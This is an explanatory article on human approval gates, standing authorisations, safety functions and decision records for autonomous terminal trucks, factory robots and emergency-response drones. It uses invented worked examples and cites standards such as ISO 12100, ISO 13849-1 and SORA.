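# Human approval and decision records for high-risk autonomous machine actions in ports, factories and emergency response

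## What an approval gate and a decision record are

An approval gate holds a physical action that an autonomous machine's planning software has chosen but not yet begun, and releases it only when a named person, or a rule that person has set, allows it. A decision record stores what the software proposed, the evidence for it, who or what decided, and what the machine then did. Driverless trucks, robots and drones can kill people or stop an essential service, so their operators need a gate that makes someone answerable for dangerous actions and a record that someone else can check.

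### One action from start to finish

In this invented example, with invented figures, a driverless terminal truck carries containers between a ship and the storage yard. A crane has stopped across its lane. The truck's cameras and laser scanners detect the crane, and its planning software plans a 60-metre detour in the opposite lane, on the wrong side of the crane. At 10 km/h, the detour would take about 22 seconds.

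The site's rules require a person's approval for driving in the opposite lane. The path is therefore only a proposed action, and the software does not send it to the motors. The truck stands with its brakes on. This is its safe state, the condition a machine goes to when it may not continue (a drone might hover and then land). At 14:02:10 the truck sends the control room a request with the path drawn on a map, live camera pictures and an expiry time of 90 seconds.

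The approver, who allows or refuses the action, is a yard controller. She looks at the pictures, radios the crane driver to make sure the crane will stay put, checks that no other truck is due in that lane, and presses "allow" at 14:02:51. The gate software checks that she has authority for this class of action, that the request has not expired, and that the path is still the one she saw. Then it releases the path, and the truck moves.

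| Part of the decision record | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| What the software proposed | Pass crane 7 in the opposite lane, 60 m, at up to 10 km/h |
| Evidence | Camera pictures, laser scan, map version, positions of nearby trucks |
| Decision | Allowed by controller 14 at 14:02:51, 41 seconds after the request |
| What the truck did | Moved off at 14:02:54, back in its own lane at 14:03:16 |

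An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, plans an action, issues commands and drives its motors. The approval gate sits between planning and command because there is no definite action to approve until the plan is made. Once the plan is under way, the software issues steering and speed commands many times a second, which nobody could approve one by one.

The crossing would have been a denied action if the controller had refused it, a site rule had blocked the path, or the 90 seconds had run out. A denied action needs a decision record just as much as an approved one. If the truck had crossed without a valid approval, perhaps because a software fault let an old approval release a new path, that would have been an unapproved execution, which the gate exists to prevent.

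She could also have issued a standing authorisation beforehand, which approves a class of actions within stated limits of place, time and conditions. For example, it could allow any truck to pass a stopped crane in blocks A to C, in daylight, when the crane's drive is locked. The record then includes the rule and the name of the person who set it. Records kept in order and protected against later changes form an audit trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct events. The audit trail covers the truck's operation. Conformity assessment is a separate procedure in which the manufacturer or an independent body shows that the truck meets the law before anyone sells or uses it.

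Some companies with driverless vehicles on public roads already work in roughly this way. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how people in remote centres help their vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who advise Aurora's trucks on request. The truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. Motional's reply, signed by Samuel Wempe, is closer to the yard example. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends an agent a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car checks its surroundings again when it acts. Nicole DuPuis's letter for May Mobility says that agents suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The company in effect gives standing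 authorisation for everything within that behaviour.

Motional also reported in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, which would include a crane across the lane. The share is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. An operator should expect its list of gated actions to go out of date as its machines improve in the same way.

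The letters give less detail about records. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. This helps show who decided, but a request that nobody opens would not start a session recording, though the truck's own log may still contain it. May Mobility writes its agents' proposals into the vehicle log and records their screens, but after the session it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent. An investigator there would depend on the screen recording to learn what the agent saw.

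### Driving, approving and supervising

People use "remote operator" for three different jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. An approver decides on one proposed action at a time and has no driving controls. A supervisor is responsible for monitoring machines in autonomous mode, can stop them, and may also be the approver.

The difference affects staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 vehicles per agent (fewer in practice, if part of the fleet is parked). That ratio can work because the agents only answer requests from the vehicles and do not continuously monitor them. A supervisor could not keep watch over that many. Waymo also separates advising a vehicle from moving it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi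 operations* (2026), only its Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla, by contrast, lets its remote staff take over and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports.

The jobs also differ in how much delay is acceptable. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established such a figure for remote assistance. At 10 km/h the hypothetical truck covers about 0.8 metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it past a crane. The yard controller can take 41 seconds because her truck is standing still, but she needs an up-to-date picture.

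Published definitions divide these jobs slightly differently. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as giving information or advice when an event calls for it, excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention. An approver fits that definition. But BSI's definition of remote driving includes monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", even if the person never touches a steering control. A supervisor ready to press a stop button could therefore count as a remote driver, so an operator who adopts these road-vehicle terms should check which duties they carry.

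The academic paper *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses another set of labels. A human in the loop takes an active part in the machine's operating cycle, a human on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, and a human in command determines how the system works at a high level. The approver is in the loop, the supervisor is on the loop, and whoever writes the standing authorisations is closest to being in command. That person probably has more influence over what the machines do than the other two.

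According to the University of York's guidance on human control, people can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do it. A supervisor who watches twenty screens and has two seconds to react has little real control, despite having the job title and a stop button.

### Safety functions and the emergency stop

Suppose a mechanic steps out from behind the crane while the truck is in the opposite lane. The move is no longer safe, and the controller has no time to withdraw her approval. A laser scanner detects the mechanic and triggers the brakes. This is a safety function, an automatic protection that works without anyone's approval. It acts after the gate, close to the motors, and no approval should be able to switch it off. Motional's cars follow the same principle and do not proceed if there is an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggested.

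An emergency stop lets a person halt motion that is already under way. Anyone near the machine should be able to use it without needing authority or giving an explanation. The gate works before the motion starts, and only people with the authority to approve can use it. If the gate software crashes, the truck should stay where it is, which causes a delay, whereas somebody may die if the scanner or the stop button fails. Leaving out a safety function because a person approves the movement would be a bad mistake, since the truck travels 2.8 metres in a second and the approver in the example needed 41 seconds to decide.

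A safety function cannot do the approver's job either. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But according to Markey's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Checking for objects in the path does not catch that kind of mistake, because the law forbids passing such a bus even when the road ahead is empty.

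A fallback to a safe state needs the same scrutiny as any other dangerous action if it moves the machine. An Aurora truck that gets no answer to its request makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, which nobody has approved at the time. This is usually the right thing to do, but *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

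### Levels of automation, consent and veto

Most of these ideas are older than driverless trucks. In supervisory control, a computer on the machine decides and acts alone for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally operates or reprograms it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied this arrangement in underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything at level 1 to a computer that decides and acts regardless of the person at level 10. At level 5 the computer acts only with the person's consent. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later applied such levels separately to four functions: acquiring information,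 analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The yard truck is highly automated in all four, except that a person must approve its choice of action when the site has gated that action. A site can therefore require approval without giving up autonomy. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, and argues that a design can have a lot of both.

Moving from level 5 (consent) to level 6 (veto) means that the truck acts if the controller doesn't respond. If the radio link fails, a truck that would have stayed put under consent drives into the opposite lane. Heavy workload has the same effect. Suppose three requests arrive together, the controller needs 12 seconds for each, and the veto window is 30 seconds (invented figures again). She has dealt with two after 24 seconds, and the third truck moves off before she has finished checking its request.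 Under consent, it would have waited the extra six seconds she needed.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that veto makes people less careful. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 participants each manage four simulated military drones with one of four versions of decision support. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Participants with this version showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what software proposes without checking it. The four versions corresponded to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the experiment did not compare veto directly with consent. Earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed included both, and found that consent had significant advantages over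 manual control, while the results for veto were mixed.

Human approval is a weak safeguard when a person gets so many requests that they stop reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this "approval fatigue" in people who oversee software agents. It proposes applying rules that block actions first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sending a person only the actions that neither set of rules covers.

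A veto is still defensible where waiting for approval is more dangerous than acting, as it may be for a drone running out of battery over a crowd. But it is a standing authorisation with a chance to cancel before a timer runs out, so the person who approved the action is whoever set the timer. The decision record should therefore read "no veto received", not "approved by controller 14".

### The machines in 2026, and what AI models change

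Ports use many driverless trucks. Port Strategy's *Felixstowe scales autonomous truck fleet* (2026) reports an order that takes the English port's fleet to 100. Port Strategy also reports that Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal has commissioned remote-controlled rail cranes. People drive these cranes remotely, so there is much less need for an approval gate. Factories use robot arms, some behind fences and some next to workers, and mobile robots that carry parts between them. Emergency services send drones ahead of their crews to look at a fire or a crash, and ground robots into places too dangerous for people.

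Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of robot: early ones that repeated fixed motions, later ones that reacted to sensors by if-then rules, and those since the 2010s that use AI to plan and to generalise beyond their original programming. If a machine runs a fixed program, engineers can list every action it might propose and decide beforehand which ones need a person's approval. They can never complete that list for a general AI model, which may turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so the gate has to hold any action that no rule covers.

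The model's confidence is not much help to the gate either. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, by Or (2026), who heads the company STATE16, offers a formal model of the authorisation step and gives the example of a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a quarter of a second of delay and a 0.2-metre margin. Something blocks the sensors' view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space. The instruction is harmless and the model may be very confident, but the robot must not make that move. The paper calls it a silent failure when such an action goes through, for example because an outdated map makes the aisle look free, and nothing crashes and no alarm sounds.

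An approver can be misled in the same way if the request shows her only the model's own map. Any mistake the model made is also in what she sees, so her approval puts her name on the record without providing an independent check. She needs some evidence that does not come from the planner, such as a raw camera image or, in the yard, a radio report from the crane driver.

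## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Before the machines start work, someone has to decide which of their possible actions a person must approve. That means listing the actions, identifying what each could harm, and rating how severe the harm would be, how often people are near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. It also means considering whether anyone can undo the action, how much time there is for approval, and whether a person would have information the machine lacks. Engineers have good methods for rating risk, but they developed them to decide how safe equipment must be, so an operator has to adapt them to decide when to ask a person.

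### Listing the actions and their hazards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), better known as ISO 12100, is the general international standard for assessing the risks of machinery. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An assessor sets the machine's limits (what it is for, where it works, for how long), identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each and judges whether it is low enough. If a risk is too high, the designer follows a fixed order, first trying to design the hazard out, then adding guards and protective devices, then giving warnings and instructions, as Fabrico's *Machinery Risk Assessment* summarises. ISO also lists measures for the machine's user to take, including supervision and permits to work. An approval gate is closest to these, so it should come late in that order. If the port in the earlier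 example could mark out a passing lane beside crane 7 that no other vehicle uses, approval might not be needed.

The 2010 edition of EN ISO 12100 was still current in August 2026. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that two drafts of its successor had failed in ballots and a third was out for comment. Under the third draft, assessors should consider AI software whose behaviour changes in unintended ways.

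Many assessors start from a list of hazard types, such as crushing, and look for where each could occur. Axelent, which makes machine guards, warns that this misses many dangerous situations, and recommends going through the machine's life task by task. A terminal truck, for example, collects containers, travels, passes obstacles, charges, breaks down and restarts. Breakdowns and restarts are easy to forget, but they are when someone is most likely to be standing next to the truck. Each task listed should name a movement and a place, such as "reverse into the crane lane at block C", because an entry like "navigation" is too vague to rate or approve.

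The list gives the hazards beside each action. For automated guided vehicles, the electronics distributor Mouser lists collisions with workers or other vehicles, objects falling from storage racks and people getting trapped in conveyor belts. It also suggests recording limits such as wet floors and steep ramps, which can later serve as conditions in a standing authorisation. If a general AI model plans the movements, the list also needs a last line for "anything else".

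### Rating the risk

For machines on the ground, the quickest method is the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. IFA (2017), a German institute for workplace safety, explains how to use it. Severity is slight if the injury normally heals, and serious if it is permanent or fatal. Exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Avoiding the harm is either possible under certain conditions or scarcely possible. Together these choices give the performance level that the safety function must reach:

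| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Dangerous failures of the safety function must average less than one in 10,000 hours at level a, and less than one in 10 million hours at level e. IFA's main example is a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. The falling knife can cut off a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it drops too fast to dodge, so the level is e. A cut from the knife at rest will generally heal, and the operator can avoid it, so the level is b.

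According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the newer edition lets an assessor rate avoiding the danger as scarcely possible for any one of three reasons: the danger develops too fast, there is no room to get away, or people cannot perceive it. Unskilled operators and complicated machines count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. The assessor also assumes that the dangerous event will happen unless there is a documented reason to rate it as unlikely. Rating it as unlikely can lower the result by one level.

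If the truck that has to pass crane 7 hit someone, the injury would be serious. People seldom walk in that lane, and at 10 km/h in daylight they would see the truck and have room to step aside, so the graph gives level c. Between two container stacks they would have no room to step aside, and the level rises to d. The level determines how reliable the automatic braking must be, but not whether a person should approve the move. The severity rating is a good first filter for that decision. A gate is worth considering for every action that could cause serious injury, and the rest can be judged on cost.

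Drones need a different method, because the people at risk are mostly strangers on the ground or in other aircraft. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) publishes one in its guidance. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which has ten steps. The operator combines the drone's size and top speed with the density of people below to get a ground risk class, then subtracts points for measures that protect those people, usually one point for each tenfold reduction in the number at risk. The operator then combines the result with the chance of meeting a manned aircraft to get a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operation needs that the drone will stay under control. EASA (2025) left version 2.0 in force when it adopted version 2.5.

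For a drone, the actions to look for are those that change who is underneath. Suppose a fire service has a drone less than a metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second. Over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, its ground risk class is 5. If most of those people are indoors and the drone would not break through a roof, the class falls to 4, and in airspace where manned aircraft are rare, the level is III. If the fire drives the residents out onto a sports field and the drone flies over them, roofs no longer protect them. Flying over a gathering of people puts the drone in class 7, and the level rises to VI. Over a street that the police have emptied and closed, it would be class 1 and level II.

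Neither method covers the loss of an essential service. ISO 12100 deals only with injury and damage to health. SORA leaves out damage to critical infrastructure because countries judge it differently and it is hard to quantify. EASA recommends assessing it separately with the organisation that runs the infrastructure. An operator should add a column for loss of service to its list, because a truck that breaks down across the only road to a quay may hurt nobody and still close the terminal for a shift.

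### Undoing, time and knowledge

IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions by AI agents. With machines, it helps to ask what undoing an action would involve. A truck can back out of the wrong lane, but a robot arm cannot reverse a cut it has made in a casting. Closing a valve falls in between because someone can reopen it, but a hospital downstream may have lost its supply by then.

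The next step is to compare the time available with the time an approver needs, and to check that the machine can wait safely. The yard truck can stand with its brakes on for as long as the controller needs, but a drone with four minutes of battery cannot hover while someone finds the duty officer. If waiting is itself dangerous, people have to decide beforehand, either by giving a standing authorisation or by choosing a safe state that the machine can enter without an answer.

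The question about knowledge is easy to skip because a person's approval sounds reassuring whether or not the person knows anything. The yard controller could get more information by radioing the crane driver, but an approver who sees only the planner's own map has nothing to add, as the silent failures described earlier show. A simple test is to ask the person proposing the gate what the approver would look at, or whom they would call, before answering. If nobody can say, the gate will delay the action and record a signature without improving the decision.

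### The four outcomes

Some actions should **never be allowed**, such as switching off a laser scanner to get past an obstacle. A rule should block them without sending a request to an approver, because under enough pressure somebody would eventually approve one. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, list bypassing safety processes among the risks of AI in systems that run essential services.

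A person approves an action **each time** if it could cause serious harm or loss, the machine can wait, and the approver has some knowledge of their own. It is better to let an action go ahead **under a standing authorisation** if someone can write down the conditions that make it safe and the site can measure them. Those conditions should allow for measurement error. A conservative check proposed by Or passes an action only if it stays within its limits for every state consistent with the sensor evidence. For example, if a truck's position could be off by half a metre, its software should treat the edge of the authorised zone as half a metre closer.

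**Automatic protection** handles the other actions, which include stopping, avoiding collisions, and small routine movements whose remaining risk the safety functions cover. Stopping must not wait for a person, because any delay adds to the stopping distance. In Or's formula, stopping distance is speed × delay, plus speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration), plus a margin. If a person took five seconds to approve the stop, the warehouse robot described earlier would need 6.65 metres instead of 0.95.

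People also miss too many unsafe requests for their approval to serve as a safety function. In an invented example, an approver gets ten requests an hour, one in 500 is unsafe, and the approver catches 70% of the unsafe ones. An unsafe action would then get through about once every 167 hours. A safety function at performance level d must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

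Restarting a machine after a stop is a good candidate for an approval gate, with an approver who can see the whole area. There is usually time to ask, and someone may be standing where the sensors cannot detect them. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to limit remote access by default, so that it cannot endanger a person whom nobody has noticed in the hazard zone.

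### When a gate is worth its cost

For actions that can damage property or hold up work but cannot kill anyone, the operator can compare costs. A gate pays when

p × d × L > cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals

where p is the chance that a proposed action is unsafe, d is the chance that the approver catches it if it is, and L is the loss if it goes ahead.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one request in 500 is unsafe (p = 0.002), the approver catches 70% of those (d = 0.7), and a collision with an unoccupied crane would cost 200,000 euros. Requiring approval then saves an average of 0.002 × 0.7 × 200,000 = 280 euros per request. The truck and the crane behind it wait 45 seconds at a combined 320 euros an hour, which costs 4 euros, and the approver spends 30 seconds at 60 euros an hour, which costs 50 cents. The approver also wrongly refuses one request in 100, at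 250 euros each time, which adds an average of 2.50 euros per request. Approval therefore costs 7 euros per request, far less than it saves. If the worst outcome were a scraped barrier costing 2,000 euros, approval would save only 2.80 euros per request and would not be worth its cost. It breaks even at a loss of 5,000 euros.

The large margin in the crane example is a bit misleading. With 200,000 euros at stake, the gate would save more than it costs even if the approver caught only 2% of unsafe proposals. Passing the test therefore does not show that the gate works well, and the operator should also compare it with other protection. Suppose the site fits a lock to the crane's drive and lets trucks pass only when the lock is on, which cuts p to 1 in 25,000. Asking a person would then save 5.60 euros on average and cost 7, so a standing authorisation can cover the move.

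It is hard to confirm that p is that low. If a site has recorded n such moves and none was unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A site would need about 75,000 moves with none unsafe to support a figure of 1 in 25,000 from its records alone, so most sites will have to rely partly on engineering arguments about the lock.

### Why possible deaths need a different rule

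Someone could put a price on a life and do the same calculation. Suppose one proposal in a million would kill a person, the price is 5 million euros, and d and the cost of a request stay the same (these figures are also invented). The gate saves 3.50 euros per request and costs 7, so by this calculation the operator should remove it. But over 2 million requests a year, removing it raises the expected number of deaths from 0.6 to 2. The operator keeps the money, while the people who might die are dock workers and passers-by. The result also depends on a price that somebody chose, since the gate would stay if a life were priced above 10 million euros, and on a value of p that nobody could have measured.

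SORA uses a fixed ceiling instead. EASA sets it at fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground, so that drones pose no more risk to them than manned aviation does. The ceiling accepts some deaths, so it does not treat a life as infinitely valuable, but it stays the same however expensive the delay becomes. ISO similarly defines adequate risk reduction for machinery as at least what the law requires, given the current state of the art.

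An operator can follow the same order. It must first bring the risk of any action that could kill below a fixed limit. The cost test can then add an approval gate, but cannot remove one needed to stay below the limit. Not every potentially fatal action needs an approver. If a person would have no time to decide or no independent knowledge, asking them will not save lives, so the operator should improve the automatic protection or forbid the action.

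### Missions, zones and single movements

The same journey can need one approval or hundreds, depending on what the person approves.

Approving a whole **mission**, such as "search the north bank for the missing walker", lets the approver consider its purpose, the airspace and who has left the area, but not what happens during the mission. Drone regulation addresses this by limiting where the drone may fly. One authorisation from the aviation authority can cover a series of flights, even at unspecified locations if the operator has shown that it can set the limits correctly each time. The limits define a volume for normal flight, a surrounding volume for recovering from problems, and a buffer on the ground. Once the drone leaves the outer volume, EASA treats the operation as out of control and emergency procedures apply.

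Approving a **zone**, such as the opposite lane in blocks A to C for the next half hour, is much like issuing a permit to work. The approver can check the zone once and then let trucks use it without further approval. But a maintenance crew may arrive ten minutes later, or two approved trucks may meet in the lane. A zone approval therefore needs an expiry time, a way for people on the ground to cancel it, and traffic control inside the zone.

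An approver who reviews a **single movement** sees its actual path and a current picture of the site, but can miss a pattern across several movements. For example, five parking moves that are each harmless may together block the fire road. There are also too many movements to review one by one. If 40 trucks each make 30 moves an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, ten people would have to approve moves without a break (these figures are also invented).

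Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) argue in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* that developers can and should use strong verification techniques, such as mathematical proof, on a system's high-level choices, but that such analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions such as classifying an image. Software can therefore check whether a planned mission obeys the site's rules, but a person probably adds more when the decision depends on a camera image. For most sites, the sensible arrangement is to approve missions or zones, let ordinary movements inside them proceed, and hold for approval any movement that crosses a boundary or relies on doubtful sensor evidence.

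### The objection to gating everything

Adding an approval gate whenever there is doubt can produce too many requests, which lead to the approval fatigue described earlier. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that either the system slows down to the approver's pace, or the approver becomes like someone who presses a button each time a light comes on. Such an approver adds no safety and cannot fairly take responsibility for the result.

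The cost test leaves out this effect because it treats each request separately. In an invented example, an approver gets ten requests an hour about possible 200,000-euro collisions and catches 70% of the unsafe ones. The site then adds 50 requests an hour about possible 2,000-euro scrapes, and the approver, now in a hurry, catches only 40% of unsafe requests of both kinds. The new gates save 80 euros an hour, but the weaker checking of the old requests loses 1,200. An operator should count this loss before adding any gate.

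The objection is right about requiring approval for every action, but it does not justify removing every approval gate. Albrecht and colleagues accept human control where it can be meaningful, and cite European guidelines under which less human oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance. An operator that removes a gate therefore needs other evidence that the action is safe. Albrecht and colleagues also point out that underwater vehicles often have links too poor for anyone to supervise each decision. A rescue robot in a cellar may have the same problem, and if it cannot reach the person who approves its actions, requiring approval only stops it from acting. The remaining gates also need checking, and IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

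### Nine actions sorted

These are starting points, and a site with different traffic or equipment may sort them differently.

| Setting | Proposed action | Main reason | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port | Pass a stopped crane in the opposite lane | The truck can wait, and the crane driver knows whether the crane will move | Approved each time |
| Port | Carry a container along a fenced lane | The site can measure speed, position and whether the gates are shut | Standing authorisation |
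| Port | Enter a lane where people are securing containers | They have no room to get clear, and the truck can wait until they leave | Never allowed |
| Factory | Restart a robot cell after someone has been inside | Someone at the cell can check that it is empty | Approved each time |
| Factory | Take another marked aisle when one is blocked | Walking speed and a working scanner keep the risk low | Standing authorisation |
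| Factory | Stop an arm when a worker comes within reach | There is no time to ask | Automatic protection |
| Emergency response | Close a gas valve with a ground robot | The gas company knows who would lose supply | Approved each time |
| Emergency response | Fly over a crowd without an authorisation that covers it | An approver cannot grant what the aviation authority has not | Never allowed |
| Emergency response | Land at a spot chosen before take-off when the battery reaches its reserve | Waiting for an answer could end in a crash | Automatic protection |

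## Building the gate between the planner and the machine

Once a site has sorted its actions, it needs software that holds the gated ones and releases each only in the form that someone approved. The yard truck's request to pass crane 7 goes through eight steps:

1. Translate the plan into one of the site's standard action types.
2. Check that the truck's picture of its surroundings is fresh.
3. Check the site's rules.
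4. Ask the approver.
5. Issue a short-lived approval for this truck, action, place and software version.
6. Check everything again at the moment of execution.
7. Watch the movement.
8. Confirm the effect.

An action under a standing authorisation skips step 4 and goes through all the others.

### From a plan to a request

A planner may produce a path, a list of waypoints or a sentence, and nobody can write rules for every possible format. The gate software therefore starts by matching the plan to a standard action type, such as "pass a stopped crane in the opposite lane", and filling in the truck, the path and the speed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which every robot skill has a machine-readable form. The form for grasping an object lists the inputs (which object, and how to grip it), what must be true beforehand (the robot can see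 the object and the arm is ready), the expected result, the risk level and a way to undo the action (letting go and pulling back). If a plan fits no type, the gate should hold it rather than pick the nearest match.

Part of this vocabulary already exists for mobile robots in factories and warehouses. VDA (2026), the German car industry's association, publishes VDA 5050, an interface between fleet-control software and robots from different makers. It defines messages for orders, actions, maps and zones. Version 3.0 is also meant for more autonomous robots, and VDA says that its zones can mark restricted areas or one-way routes for robots that choose their own paths. But Wagner, Toenning and colleagues point out in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* that the interface has no built-in way for a person to take over a stuck robot, so suppliers usually add their own. The paper proposes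 an extension for this. Until suppliers adopt something like it, a site should check that a remote takeover passes through the gate like any other movement.

Some AI models turn camera images directly into continuous movement, so the gate has no separate actions to match. Qin and colleagues suggest either having the gate limit the robot's speed and workspace, or putting the model under a planner that requests named skills, such as "pick up the casting", for the model to carry out. The second option suits human approval better, because an approver can judge whether a robot should pick up a casting but cannot judge a stream of joint speeds.

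### Five possible decisions

The formal model by Or, whose company works in this field, comes from a literature review of May 2026 and has no experiment behind it, but it is a handy way to specify what the gate must decide. The decision depends on four things:

decision = G(action, state, constraints, evidence)

The state is the machine's estimate of the world, the constraints are the physical limits and site rules in force, and the evidence concerns how reliable that estimate is. The decision is to authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate. G authorises an action only if it passes seven checks. The action must fit the task, rest on a reliable estimate, be physically possible, stay safe for as long as it lasts and obey the site's rules. There must also be a fallback and a record that someone can later reconstruct.

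Keeping the state apart from the evidence is probably the most useful part of the model. "The aisle is clear" is an estimate of the state, while "the last scan is two seconds old and a pallet hides half the aisle" is evidence about it. If the evidence was too weak, Or counts the authorisation as a silent failure, even if the aisle turned out to be empty. An operator who counts only collisions would miss these failures.

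The warehouse robot mentioned earlier is an example of how the decision works. Its proposed speed is 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared.

| Part of the stopping distance | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel before the brakes act | 1.2 × 0.25 | 0.30 m |
| Braking | 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) | 0.45 m |
| Safety margin | fixed | 0.20 m |
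| Total | | 0.95 m |

With only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, the gate must refuse the move as proposed. It could instead modify the move by limiting the robot to 1.0 metre per second. At that speed the robot needs 0.25 + 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.76 metres, which fits. If the sensor data cannot reliably establish any clearance, the gate should block the move or fall back, for example by keeping the robot where it is with its brakes on.

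Escalating to a person helps only if that person has better evidence, such as a view from a camera at the far end of the aisle. Approval does not shorten the stopping distance, so the software shouldn't let anyone approve a speed of 1.2 metres per second with 0.8 metres of clearance just because they are authorised to approve moves in that aisle.

The same formula also limits how old the sensor data may be. If the scan is half a second older than the designers assumed, the robot travels another 0.6 metres before it reacts, and the total rises to 1.55 metres. Each input therefore needs a maximum age, and the gate should reject any request that relies on older data.

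The rules should run before the request reaches a person. Qin and colleagues give the example of a rule that lowers a robot's force and speed for grasping something in a workspace it shares with people. If this rule ran after the approval, the approver would have judged a different movement from the one the robot makes.

### Tying the approval to one action

When the yard controller presses "allow", the gate creates an approval that should apply only to this crossing. A log line with her name is not enough. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for software agents that merge code or publish text, the line "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the work she approved or under which rules. In the paper's design, only one small program holds the credential needed to perform the action, and it acts only under four conditions. The required approval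 step must be on the route the software actually took. The approval must have been given under the same version of the rules. The action must be identical to the one approved. Finally, if the software reuses an earlier decision or applies an automatic rule, that step must pass its own checks and create a new record.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an expiry time to each approval and limits it to a single use. The paper's software marks an approval as used just before the action's first effect, so a repeated command cannot reuse it. The approval stays marked as used even if the program then crashes.

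The truck's approval might look like this (all values invented):

| What the approval fixes | Value | What makes it invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Truck 27 | Any other truck presents it |
| Action | A corridor 3.5 m wide and 60 m long, up to 10 km/h | The truck plans a path outside the corridor |
| Place and conditions | Beside crane 7, with the crane's drive off | The crane's drive comes on |
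| Versions | Planner 8.2, map 311, site rules 14 | Someone updates any of them |
| Time | 14:02:51 to 14:03:01, for one start | The 10 seconds pass, or the truck starts |

Planning software adjusts its path all the time, so an approval for one exact line would be out of date within a second. If the controller instead approves a corridor and a top speed, the truck can steer round a pothole without a new approval.

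The 10-second limit applies only to the start, and its length should depend on how quickly the scene can change. If a person or vehicle enters the lane twice an hour on average (another invented figure), the chance of an entry is about 0.6% within 10 seconds of the approval and about 5% within 90 seconds. The truck's own sensors should detect most of these changes, but a shorter limit is still better because it leaves fewer to detect.

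The controller took 41 seconds to answer, so her pictures were at least that old by the time the approval arrived. Before the truck releases its brakes, the gate repeats the earlier checks with current data and compares the planned movement with the approved one. The comparison and the release have to be a single operation, because otherwise something could change between them. For excavators, *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) proposes the same combination of permission for an exact motion, release in one indivisible step, and further checks at intervals while the machine moves.

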